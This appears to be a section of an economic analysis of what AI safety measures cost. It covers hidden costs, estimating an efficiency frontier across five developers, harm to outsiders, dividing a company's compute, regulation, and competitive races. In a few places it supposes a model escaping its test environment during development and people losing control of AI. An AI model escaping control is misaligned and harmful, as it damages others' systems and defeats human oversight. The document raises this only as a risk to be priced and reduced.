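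Two well-known studies from 2001 give different estimates of b, the increase in total cost associated with an extra dollar of visible environmental cost. *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, by Joshi, Krishnan and Lave, examined 55 American steel mills and put the increase at $10 to $11, of which $9 or $10 was hidden. *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, by Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, used factory data from several manufacturing industries. Its preferred estimates were below a dollar, which would mean that reported costs exaggerate the burden, though the margin of error was wide.

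The costs are hard to estimate partly because factories differ in ways the data don't capture. An old mill may be both dirty and expensive to run, so comparing it with other mills can make the costs of its age look like costs of environmental rules. Morgenstern and colleagues' preferred estimates compare each factory with itself over time, which removes any difference that stays the same from year to year. This also removes much of the information, which helps explain the wide margin.

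These studies show that b can't be assumed to equal 1, even in an industry with decades of detailed records. They don't give a multiplier for AI, though. The estimate of $10 to $11 is for one additional dollar of spending, not the average dollar, and multiplying Anthropic's 6 percent by ten would give an absurd result.

For AI, b would depend heavily on which spending a company classifies as safety. Anthropic counts only work that has no capability benefit, so almost none of its reported safety spending serves another purpose. Most of the costs that might be missing, such as rejected methods and the safety part of mixed training, would push b above 1. A company that counted its whole RLHF run as safety would report a much larger figure, but it would have paid for most of the run anyway, so b could be well below 1. Two otherwise identical companies could therefore have hidden costs of opposite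 sign because they classify spending differently.

### Too few developers to estimate a frontier

Studies of steel and paper can compare dozens of plants, but Epoch AI's list of the best-resourced frontier developers has only five entries: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the laboratories within Google and Meta. Even if all five disclosed their accounts, there would be too few of them for the standard statistical methods of estimating a production frontier to work.

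Farrell's approach, which economists developed into a method called data envelopment analysis, scores each producer against the best combination of the others. A developer that gets more coding ability per dollar than anyone else receives a perfect score, because no combination of its rivals can match it on coding. If five developers each lead in one of coding, mathematics, images, biology and safety, all five get perfect scores, even if each wastes half its money. Adding another product can never lower a developer's score, so counting safety as a product makes some developers look more efficient simply because more products are counted.

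Cooper, Seiford and Tone's textbook *Data Envelopment Analysis* (2007) gives a rule of thumb that the number of producers should be at least the larger of m × s and 3 × (m + s), where m is the number of inputs and s is the number of outputs. For three inputs (chips, staff and data) and four outputs (coding, mathematics, biology and safety), that is 21 developers. Kneip, Park and Simar (1998) showed that the error of the usual estimator shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(m+s+1)), where n is the number of producers. With seven inputs and outputs the exponent is −1/4, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many developers.

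The main alternative, stochastic frontier analysis, allows for luck. It splits each producer's unexplained cost into two parts:

ln(actual cost) = ln(minimum cost) + v + u

Here v is ordinary noise, which can raise or lower cost, and u is inefficiency, which can only raise it. The method separates them by skewness, because noise is symmetrical but inefficiency produces a long tail of expensive producers. If u follows the usual half-normal distribution and there is no noise, the skewness is about 1. With five observations, the standard error of a skewness estimate is about 0.9, so the data could not distinguish an industry with serious waste from one with none.

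Analysts could count models instead of companies. Ho and colleagues collected scores for 179 models, but models from one developer share methods, staff and habits, so ten of them provide much less information than ten companies would. The models also come from different years, so the older ones would look wasteful as the frontier moved. Outsiders don't know what most of the models cost.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies could immediately fix part of that last problem by publishing the compute used to train each model. This figure would be more useful for measuring the tax than another safety share, because a compute slowdown can't be calculated without it. It would need a careful definition. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but developers now also spend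 substantial compute on generating data and teaching models to reason. A company that published only its pretraining compute would leave out the stage where most safety training happens.

A large developer could do better with its own records. It runs many experiments every month, some with a given safety measure and some without, and could analyze them as Joshi and colleagues analyzed steel mills. It could also assign the measure at random, which no regulator could do with steel mills. The results would cover only one company's methods, and mostly small models, but would come from far more than five observations.

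Detailed compute accounts and development budgets may be hard to publish because they can contain information useful to competitors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it. Evidence of waste would probably be withheld for the same reason, since showing that a safety measure costs more than it needs to means describing a cheaper method, which could help competitors build frontier models.

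## Whose valuation decides whether a changed mix is a loss

If a developer published complete accounts and somebody worked out the minimum cost of its model, we would know the productive loss but not the allocative loss, which depends on whose valuation of the capabilities we use. So far, V has meant what a model is worth to its users. But a model also affects people who neither sell it nor use it, and counting those effects can turn an allocative loss into a gain.

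### The worked example with outside harm

In the worked example, the baseline model was worth $180 million and cost $100 million, while the safer model was worth $170 million and cost $97 million. The safer model cost $5 million more than necessary, and the allocative loss was $2 million.

Now suppose that the first model would also have done $30 million of harm to outsiders, perhaps because criminals would have used it to break into hospital computers, and that the second does only $3 million. Write D(y) for this harm. Society's allocative loss is then

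[V(y₀) − C(y₀) − D(y₀)] − [V(y₁) − C(y₁) − D(y₁)]

= (180 − 100 − 30) − (170 − 92 − 3) = 50 − 75 = −25

The allocative loss of 2 has become a gain of 25. The productive loss is still 97 − 92 = 5, so society gains 20 overall. A developer that received the whole value of its model as revenue would compare 80 with 73 and build the first model, while society would compare 50 with 70 and prefer the second model.

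The new mix is better for society if it avoids more than $2 million of harm, but the safety measure as a whole also causes a $5 million productive loss, so it is worthwhile only if it avoids more than $7 million. Suppose it avoided $6 million. Society would then lose $1 million, even though the new mix was better. Of the productive loss, $2 million was waste, and removing it would turn society's loss into a $1 million gain.

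Subtracting the harm when safety is already listed as a product would count the same benefit twice. If the extra safety is valued at 27 instead of the earlier table's 9, the productive loss is 2 and the allocative loss is −22, which again add up to −20.

The productive loss stays at 5 only if the harm depends on which model the developer delivers, not on how the developer builds it. If a model can escape from its test environment during development and damage other companies' systems, the cheapest method for the developer may not be the cheapest for society. C would then have to include that damage.

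### What a developer's revenue leaves out

Economists call a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who didn't consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm but aren't customers, so the developer's revenue doesn't fall. Companies have less reason to prevent such harms when the damage is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source.

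*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) puts this into a formula for a firm that deploys AI and may suffer a security breach as a result:

W = π − e × p × L

W is the benefit to society, π is the firm's profit after its own expected losses, p is the probability of a breach, L is what a breach costs the firm, and e is what outsiders lose for each dollar the firm loses. If outsiders lose $4 for each dollar the firm loses, society should treat a breach as five times as costly as the firm does. In this model, the best level of deployment for society is never higher than the level the firm would choose. This is partly because the formula includes harm to outsiders but no benefits to them.

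A provider's revenue may not reflect the full value of safety training, even when the harm falls on paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. More safety training would prevent some of these accidents, but the provider pays for the training before it negotiates its fee, so it may recover only part of what the agencies save. Suppose that $1 million of training would save the agencies $1.5 million and the provider could recover half of that. The provider would lose $250,000 by doing the training, so it would choose not to, even though the industry as a whole would gain $500,000.

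Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful. The result is therefore about too little spending on an otherwise unchanged product, not about whether a developer will choose the right mix.

### Outside benefits and disputed harms

Developers' revenue also leaves out some benefits. Knowledge of how viruses enter cells is useful for designing vaccines, and someone defending a network needs to find the same software flaws as an attacker. People who stay healthy because of a vaccine don't pay the company whose model helped design it, and a hospital doesn't pay when it avoids an attack because a volunteer used a model to repair widely used software. Society may therefore lose much more than the developer does when virology or hacking skills are removed.

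The table revalues the same two models under different assumptions, in millions of dollars. The productive loss is 5 in every row.

| What the valuer counts | Harm avoided | Outside benefits lost | Allocative loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and customers only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Outside harm as well | 27 | 0 | −25 | −20 |
| Outside harm, estimated at a tenth as much | 2.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 4.3 |
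| Outside harm and lost research | 27 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| A tenth of the harm, and lost research | 2.7 | 30 | 29.3 | 34.3 |

A tenfold disagreement about expected harm is not extreme for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a model that raises its probability by 30 in a million causes $30 million in expected harm, and one that raises it by 3 in a million causes $3 million. No existing test can distinguish those probabilities. O'Brien and colleagues could measure how much knowledge about biological threats their filters removed, but not how many attacks the filters would prevent.

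Only harms and benefits that depend on the model should count. If an attacker could get the same help from a textbook or another company's model, removing it from this one prevents little harm. Likewise, a vaccine laboratory with good specialist software may lose little without a general chatbot's help.

Limiting an ability to vetted users can make the disagreement matter less. Suppose vetted access preserved $25 million of the $30 million in research benefits but allowed another $2 million of harm. The fourth row's allocative loss of $5 million would then become a gain of $18 million. Vetting works best when the people who produce the benefits are easy to identify, which is more likely for vaccine laboratories than for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

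### Dividing a whole company's compute

A company faces a similar choice when it divides its compute. Gan models an AI laboratory with assumed baseline shares of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Any extra compute for safety has to come from capability research or customers.

The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. During this period, people might permanently lose control of AI. A regulator tries to minimize that risk within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the period, or about two months' worth, and no capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

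If customers give up the compute, they get less service for now, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. Within the limit, safety's share can rise to about 15 percent while the customers' share falls to about 35 percent. If capability research gives up the compute, each new capability arrives later, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for it, but the world also spends longer at each dangerous level. At the baseline, compute taken from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than the same amount taken from customers.

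However, slowing capability research also delays the point when it finishes and its compute becomes available to customers. How much service customers lose from that delay depends on how much of the compute they could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95 percent, so the delay would lose them a lot of service. Taking compute from capability research would then remove 0.062 units of risk for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers. If customers could use none of the freed compute, the figure for capability research would rise to 0.111, so taking compute from research would lose less service for the same reduction in risk.

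If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once capability research is finished, taking extra safety compute from them loses less than taking it from capability research. Below that break-even point, taking it from capability research loses less. The 63.5 percent is therefore a prediction about future demand, not a recommended share for anyone's current budget.

The calculation assumes that the value of customer services grows with the square root of the compute behind them. If customers have a share i just before capability research ends and i_c just after, the value of their services rises by

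√(i_c / i) − 1

When i is 35.2 percent, the increase is 64 percent if customers can use all the freed compute and 13 percent if they can use none. Capability research is the cheaper source when the increase is below 34 percent, which corresponds to an i_c of 63.5 percent.

The next table shows how this threshold moves when one assumption changes. A threshold above 100 percent means capability research is the cheaper source no matter how much compute customers could use.

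| Changed assumption | Threshold (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5 |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4 |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6 |
| Research speed responds less to compute (exponent 0.3, not 0.5) | 98.2 |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116.0 |
| Customers may lose three times as much service | 106.5 |
| Extra service loses value faster (power 0.25, not 0.5) | 239.9 |
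| Extra service loses value more slowly (power 0.75) | 42.9 |
| The period lasts 36 months, not 18 | 60.9 |

Of these changes, the change in how customer services are valued has the largest effect. Gan describes it as a choice about valuation, not an estimate, so two regulators who agree on all the technical facts could still disagree about who should give up the compute.

Gan concludes that Anthropic should take compute for safety from capability research. In Gan's model, this is always the smaller loss when capability research makes up more than about 64 percent of compute spending. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal work, so the research share may be below 64 percent.

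The probabilities of catastrophe in the model are also assumptions. The main figure, 75 percent without extra safety work, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The best schedule of extra safety work paid for by customers, with most of the work done early, lowers it to 51 percent. The same approach lowers a starting probability of 25 percent to 14 percent, and one of 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

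The threshold is 63.5 percent in all three cases because changing the overall level of risk affects both sources of compute equally. But the starting probability strongly affects whether the sacrifice is worthwhile, since customers give up the same services for a reduction of 24 percentage points in one case and 2.4 in another. The model doesn't address whether the reduction in risk justifies the lost services, because the regulator's limit on those losses is fixed in advance.

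Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. He tests 13 possibilities and compares each result with the best fixed shares a fully informed regulator could have chosen. When customers can use all the freed compute, the worst shortfall is 5.90 percentage points of catastrophe probability, which occurs when safety work also advances capability. Knowing beforehand whether safety work does this would eliminate the shortfall, but knowing whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

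When safety work also speeds up capability, customers lose less because better models arrive sooner. A regulator who knew this could require more safety work within the same limit, so joint costs are a problem for regulators as well as accountants. The productivity of safety research, by contrast, doesn't change how much customers lose from a given division between safety and capability work, and it barely changes which division is best.

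### Cheaper methods or a choice of capabilities

More efficient methods can reduce a productive loss without anyone having to agree on what virology is worth. But a company that pays for the research to find them may not get much of the benefit, because other developers can copy the result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied for this reason and because much of its cost is fixed and upfront. AI companies could share the cost of such research if governments required them to insure themselves through an insurer that the companies owned jointly.

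Rules can also make safety more expensive than it needs to be, particularly if they prescribe a technique. If a law in 2025 had required developers to run a separate classifier on every exchange, it would have prohibited Anthropic's newer and much cheaper system, which checks most exchanges with only a simple probe. A law that instead limited how often attacks succeed would have allowed the newer system.

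Such outcome rules suit everyday harmful answers better than catastrophes, which are too rare to count. They can also change the capability mix by accident. If a rule only limits harmful answers about biology, the cheapest way for a developer to comply may be to remove most of biology from the model. That would reduce productive loss but increase allocative loss, so a good outcome rule would also need to protect useful answers.

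In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises spending on safety, but a very strict one reduces profits so much that the provider may leave the market. If it does, society loses every capability the provider offered, which is a much larger change in the mix than the rule was meant to cause.

Judging an allocative loss requires deciding which capabilities should exist and who should have them. A better method can make it easier to remove a model's ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack, but someone still has to decide whether a public model should have that ability. A government can decide directly, by forbidding or licensing the ability, or it can charge developers for the expected harm and let them decide.

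The worked example shows how much the design of a charge matters. In this example, the developer receives the model's whole value as revenue, and the figures are in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Profit from baseline model | Profit from safer model | Developer builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 80 | 73 | Baseline |
| Charge equal to outside harm | 50 | 70 | Safer |
| Tax of 20% on all spending | 60 | 53.6 | Baseline |

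The spending tax, which resembles a tax on compute, reduces the profit from both models by nearly the same amount, so it doesn't change the choice between them. A charge for harm does change it, but somebody has to estimate the harm, and the estimates may differ tenfold. Charging only after the damage occurs avoids the need for an estimate, but a company that had caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe couldn't pay for it.

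Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, agree that taxing harmful side effects can make an economy more efficient. They also argue that taxes on compute would distort investment until AI systems, rather than people, absorb a growing share of the economy's resources. But they consider taxes as a way to raise revenue and explicitly leave out harm from AI. Their argument is therefore weaker against a compute tax meant to slow dangerous development, because reducing investment may be the purpose of that tax.

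### When deliberate waste can be justified

Treating the two losses separately assumes that society should first choose the capabilities it wants and then have developers produce them as cheaply as possible. *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (Diamond and Mirrlees, 1971) supports this assumption. It proves that a government with the right taxes should usually keep production efficient, even if it cannot achieve the distribution of income it wants.

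One version of their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the economy is below its production frontier, so that it could produce a little more of everything.
2. The government could then pay everyone a slightly larger grant. People would buy a little more, and the economy could still supply it.
3. Everyone who wanted more would be better off, so the original position was not the best available.

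It follows that governments should not tax intermediate goods, which firms use to make other things. A tax on chips raises the price of AI services and also pushes developers towards a more expensive mix of inputs. The government could raise the same revenue by taxing the services directly, without that waste.

The theorem requires a government that can tax any transaction between producers and consumers at any rate. No government can easily tax an answer that helps an attacker at a different rate from one that helps a vaccine researcher. If the right tax isn't available, deliberate waste can be better than doing nothing.

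Suppose an AI service costs $6 to provide and each use does $5 of harm to outsiders. A hundred people value it at $10 and ten at $20, and the price equals the developer's cost. Without any rule, all 110 buy it. If the government makes the developer complete a pointless procedure costing $5 per use, or taxes each use at $5, the price rises to $11 and only the ten who value it at $20 still buy it.

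| Rule | Uses | Benefit to society ($) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | −10 |
| Pointless procedure | 10 | 40 |
| Tax | 10 | 90 |

The procedure wastes $50 but leaves society $50 better off than no rule. The tax is better still, because the government can spend the $50 on something useful.

Jacquet and Lehmann (2025), in *Generalized Production Efficiency*, show that having the right tax instruments matters more than most of the theorem's other assumptions. Their version allows for imperfect competition and other market failures, and doesn't require existing taxes to be optimal. But the tax system must be able to target income from each factor of production separately, to compensate people for changes in wages or returns to capital. They warn that many countries' tax systems are not flexible enough. A regulator that can't separate dangerous uses of AI from harmless ones has a similar problem,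 although the paper itself is about redistribution.

The usual argument for efficiency also depends on society and consumers agreeing about what is valuable. Diamond and Mirrlees give an example with a single consumer whose preferences differ from society's. The best plan the government can achieve there lies inside the production frontier, because society would rather leave some capacity unused than produce more of what the consumer wants. The same kind of disagreement arises when customers value a model's hacking skills more than society does.

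The theorem also assumes that production itself does not harm consumers. Diamond and Mirrlees thought efficiency would probably still be desirable if consumers harmed one another, although they had not examined that case in detail. The theorem may therefore be a fair guide when a customer misuses a model, but it is a poor one when the danger comes from the developer's own work, such as a model escaping during training, because a cheaper method of production may be more dangerous.

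The theorem also assumes that firms are too small to affect prices and that any pure profits go to the government. The few companies that build frontier models don't fit these assumptions well. Jacquet and Lehmann's version suggests that market power is less of an obstacle than the original paper implied.

### Rivals that pay neither cost

A developer's rivals may refuse to spend money on safeguards or to give up any capability. Diamond and Mirrlees considered only foreign countries whose reactions were predictable, and "reluctantly" left out strategic situations in which each side tries to anticipate the other. AI developers often compete in this strategic way.

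Removing a capability from one model does little to reduce harm if attackers can easily get it elsewhere. Suppose, in the worked example, that a careless rival sells a model with the abilities the careful developer removed, and everyone who wanted to misuse them switches to it. The harm is then $30 million whether or not the careful developer removes them. The careful developer's allocative gain of $25 million turns back into a loss of $2 million, and the productive loss of $5 million remains.

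Safeguards against a developer losing control of its own model are more robust, because a rival can't undo them by offering an alternative. In the basic version of the race that Jensen and colleagues model, each developer has its own chance of avoiding a disaster, and multiplying these gives the chance that nobody causes one. If two developers each have a 90 percent chance, the overall chance is 81 percent. If one raises its chance to 99 percent, the overall chance rises to about 89 percent, but it can't exceed 90 percent unless the other developer improves too. Everyone benefits from the lower risk, although the careful developer bears the whole burden of reducing it.

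The careful developer may also fall behind. In the same model, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If two developers perform equally and one gives up a tenth of its performance, its chance falls from 50 to about 47 percent. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely if it only intensifies the race.

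A rule that binds every developer in a country removes the disadvantage at home but not abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries won't do the same. Diamond and Mirrlees argue that imports sold directly to consumers should face the same tax as domestic goods, which suggests a partial answer. A country could likewise apply its charges or limits to every AI service sold there, wherever the developer trained the model. This would protect domestic developers from careless foreign rivals in their home market. It would not stop people from downloading a foreign model with published weights or address the risk of a foreign developer losing control of its own system.

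Safeguards that need less compute can help even without an agreement between countries. A rival that cares little about outsiders is unlikely to accept the 24 percent of extra compute that Anthropic's first classifiers needed, but it might accept the newer system's 1 percent to avoid a scandal. Governments and careful developers therefore have a reason to share low-compute safety methods, even with competitors, unless a method would also make the competitor's models more capable, since sharing it could speed up the race.
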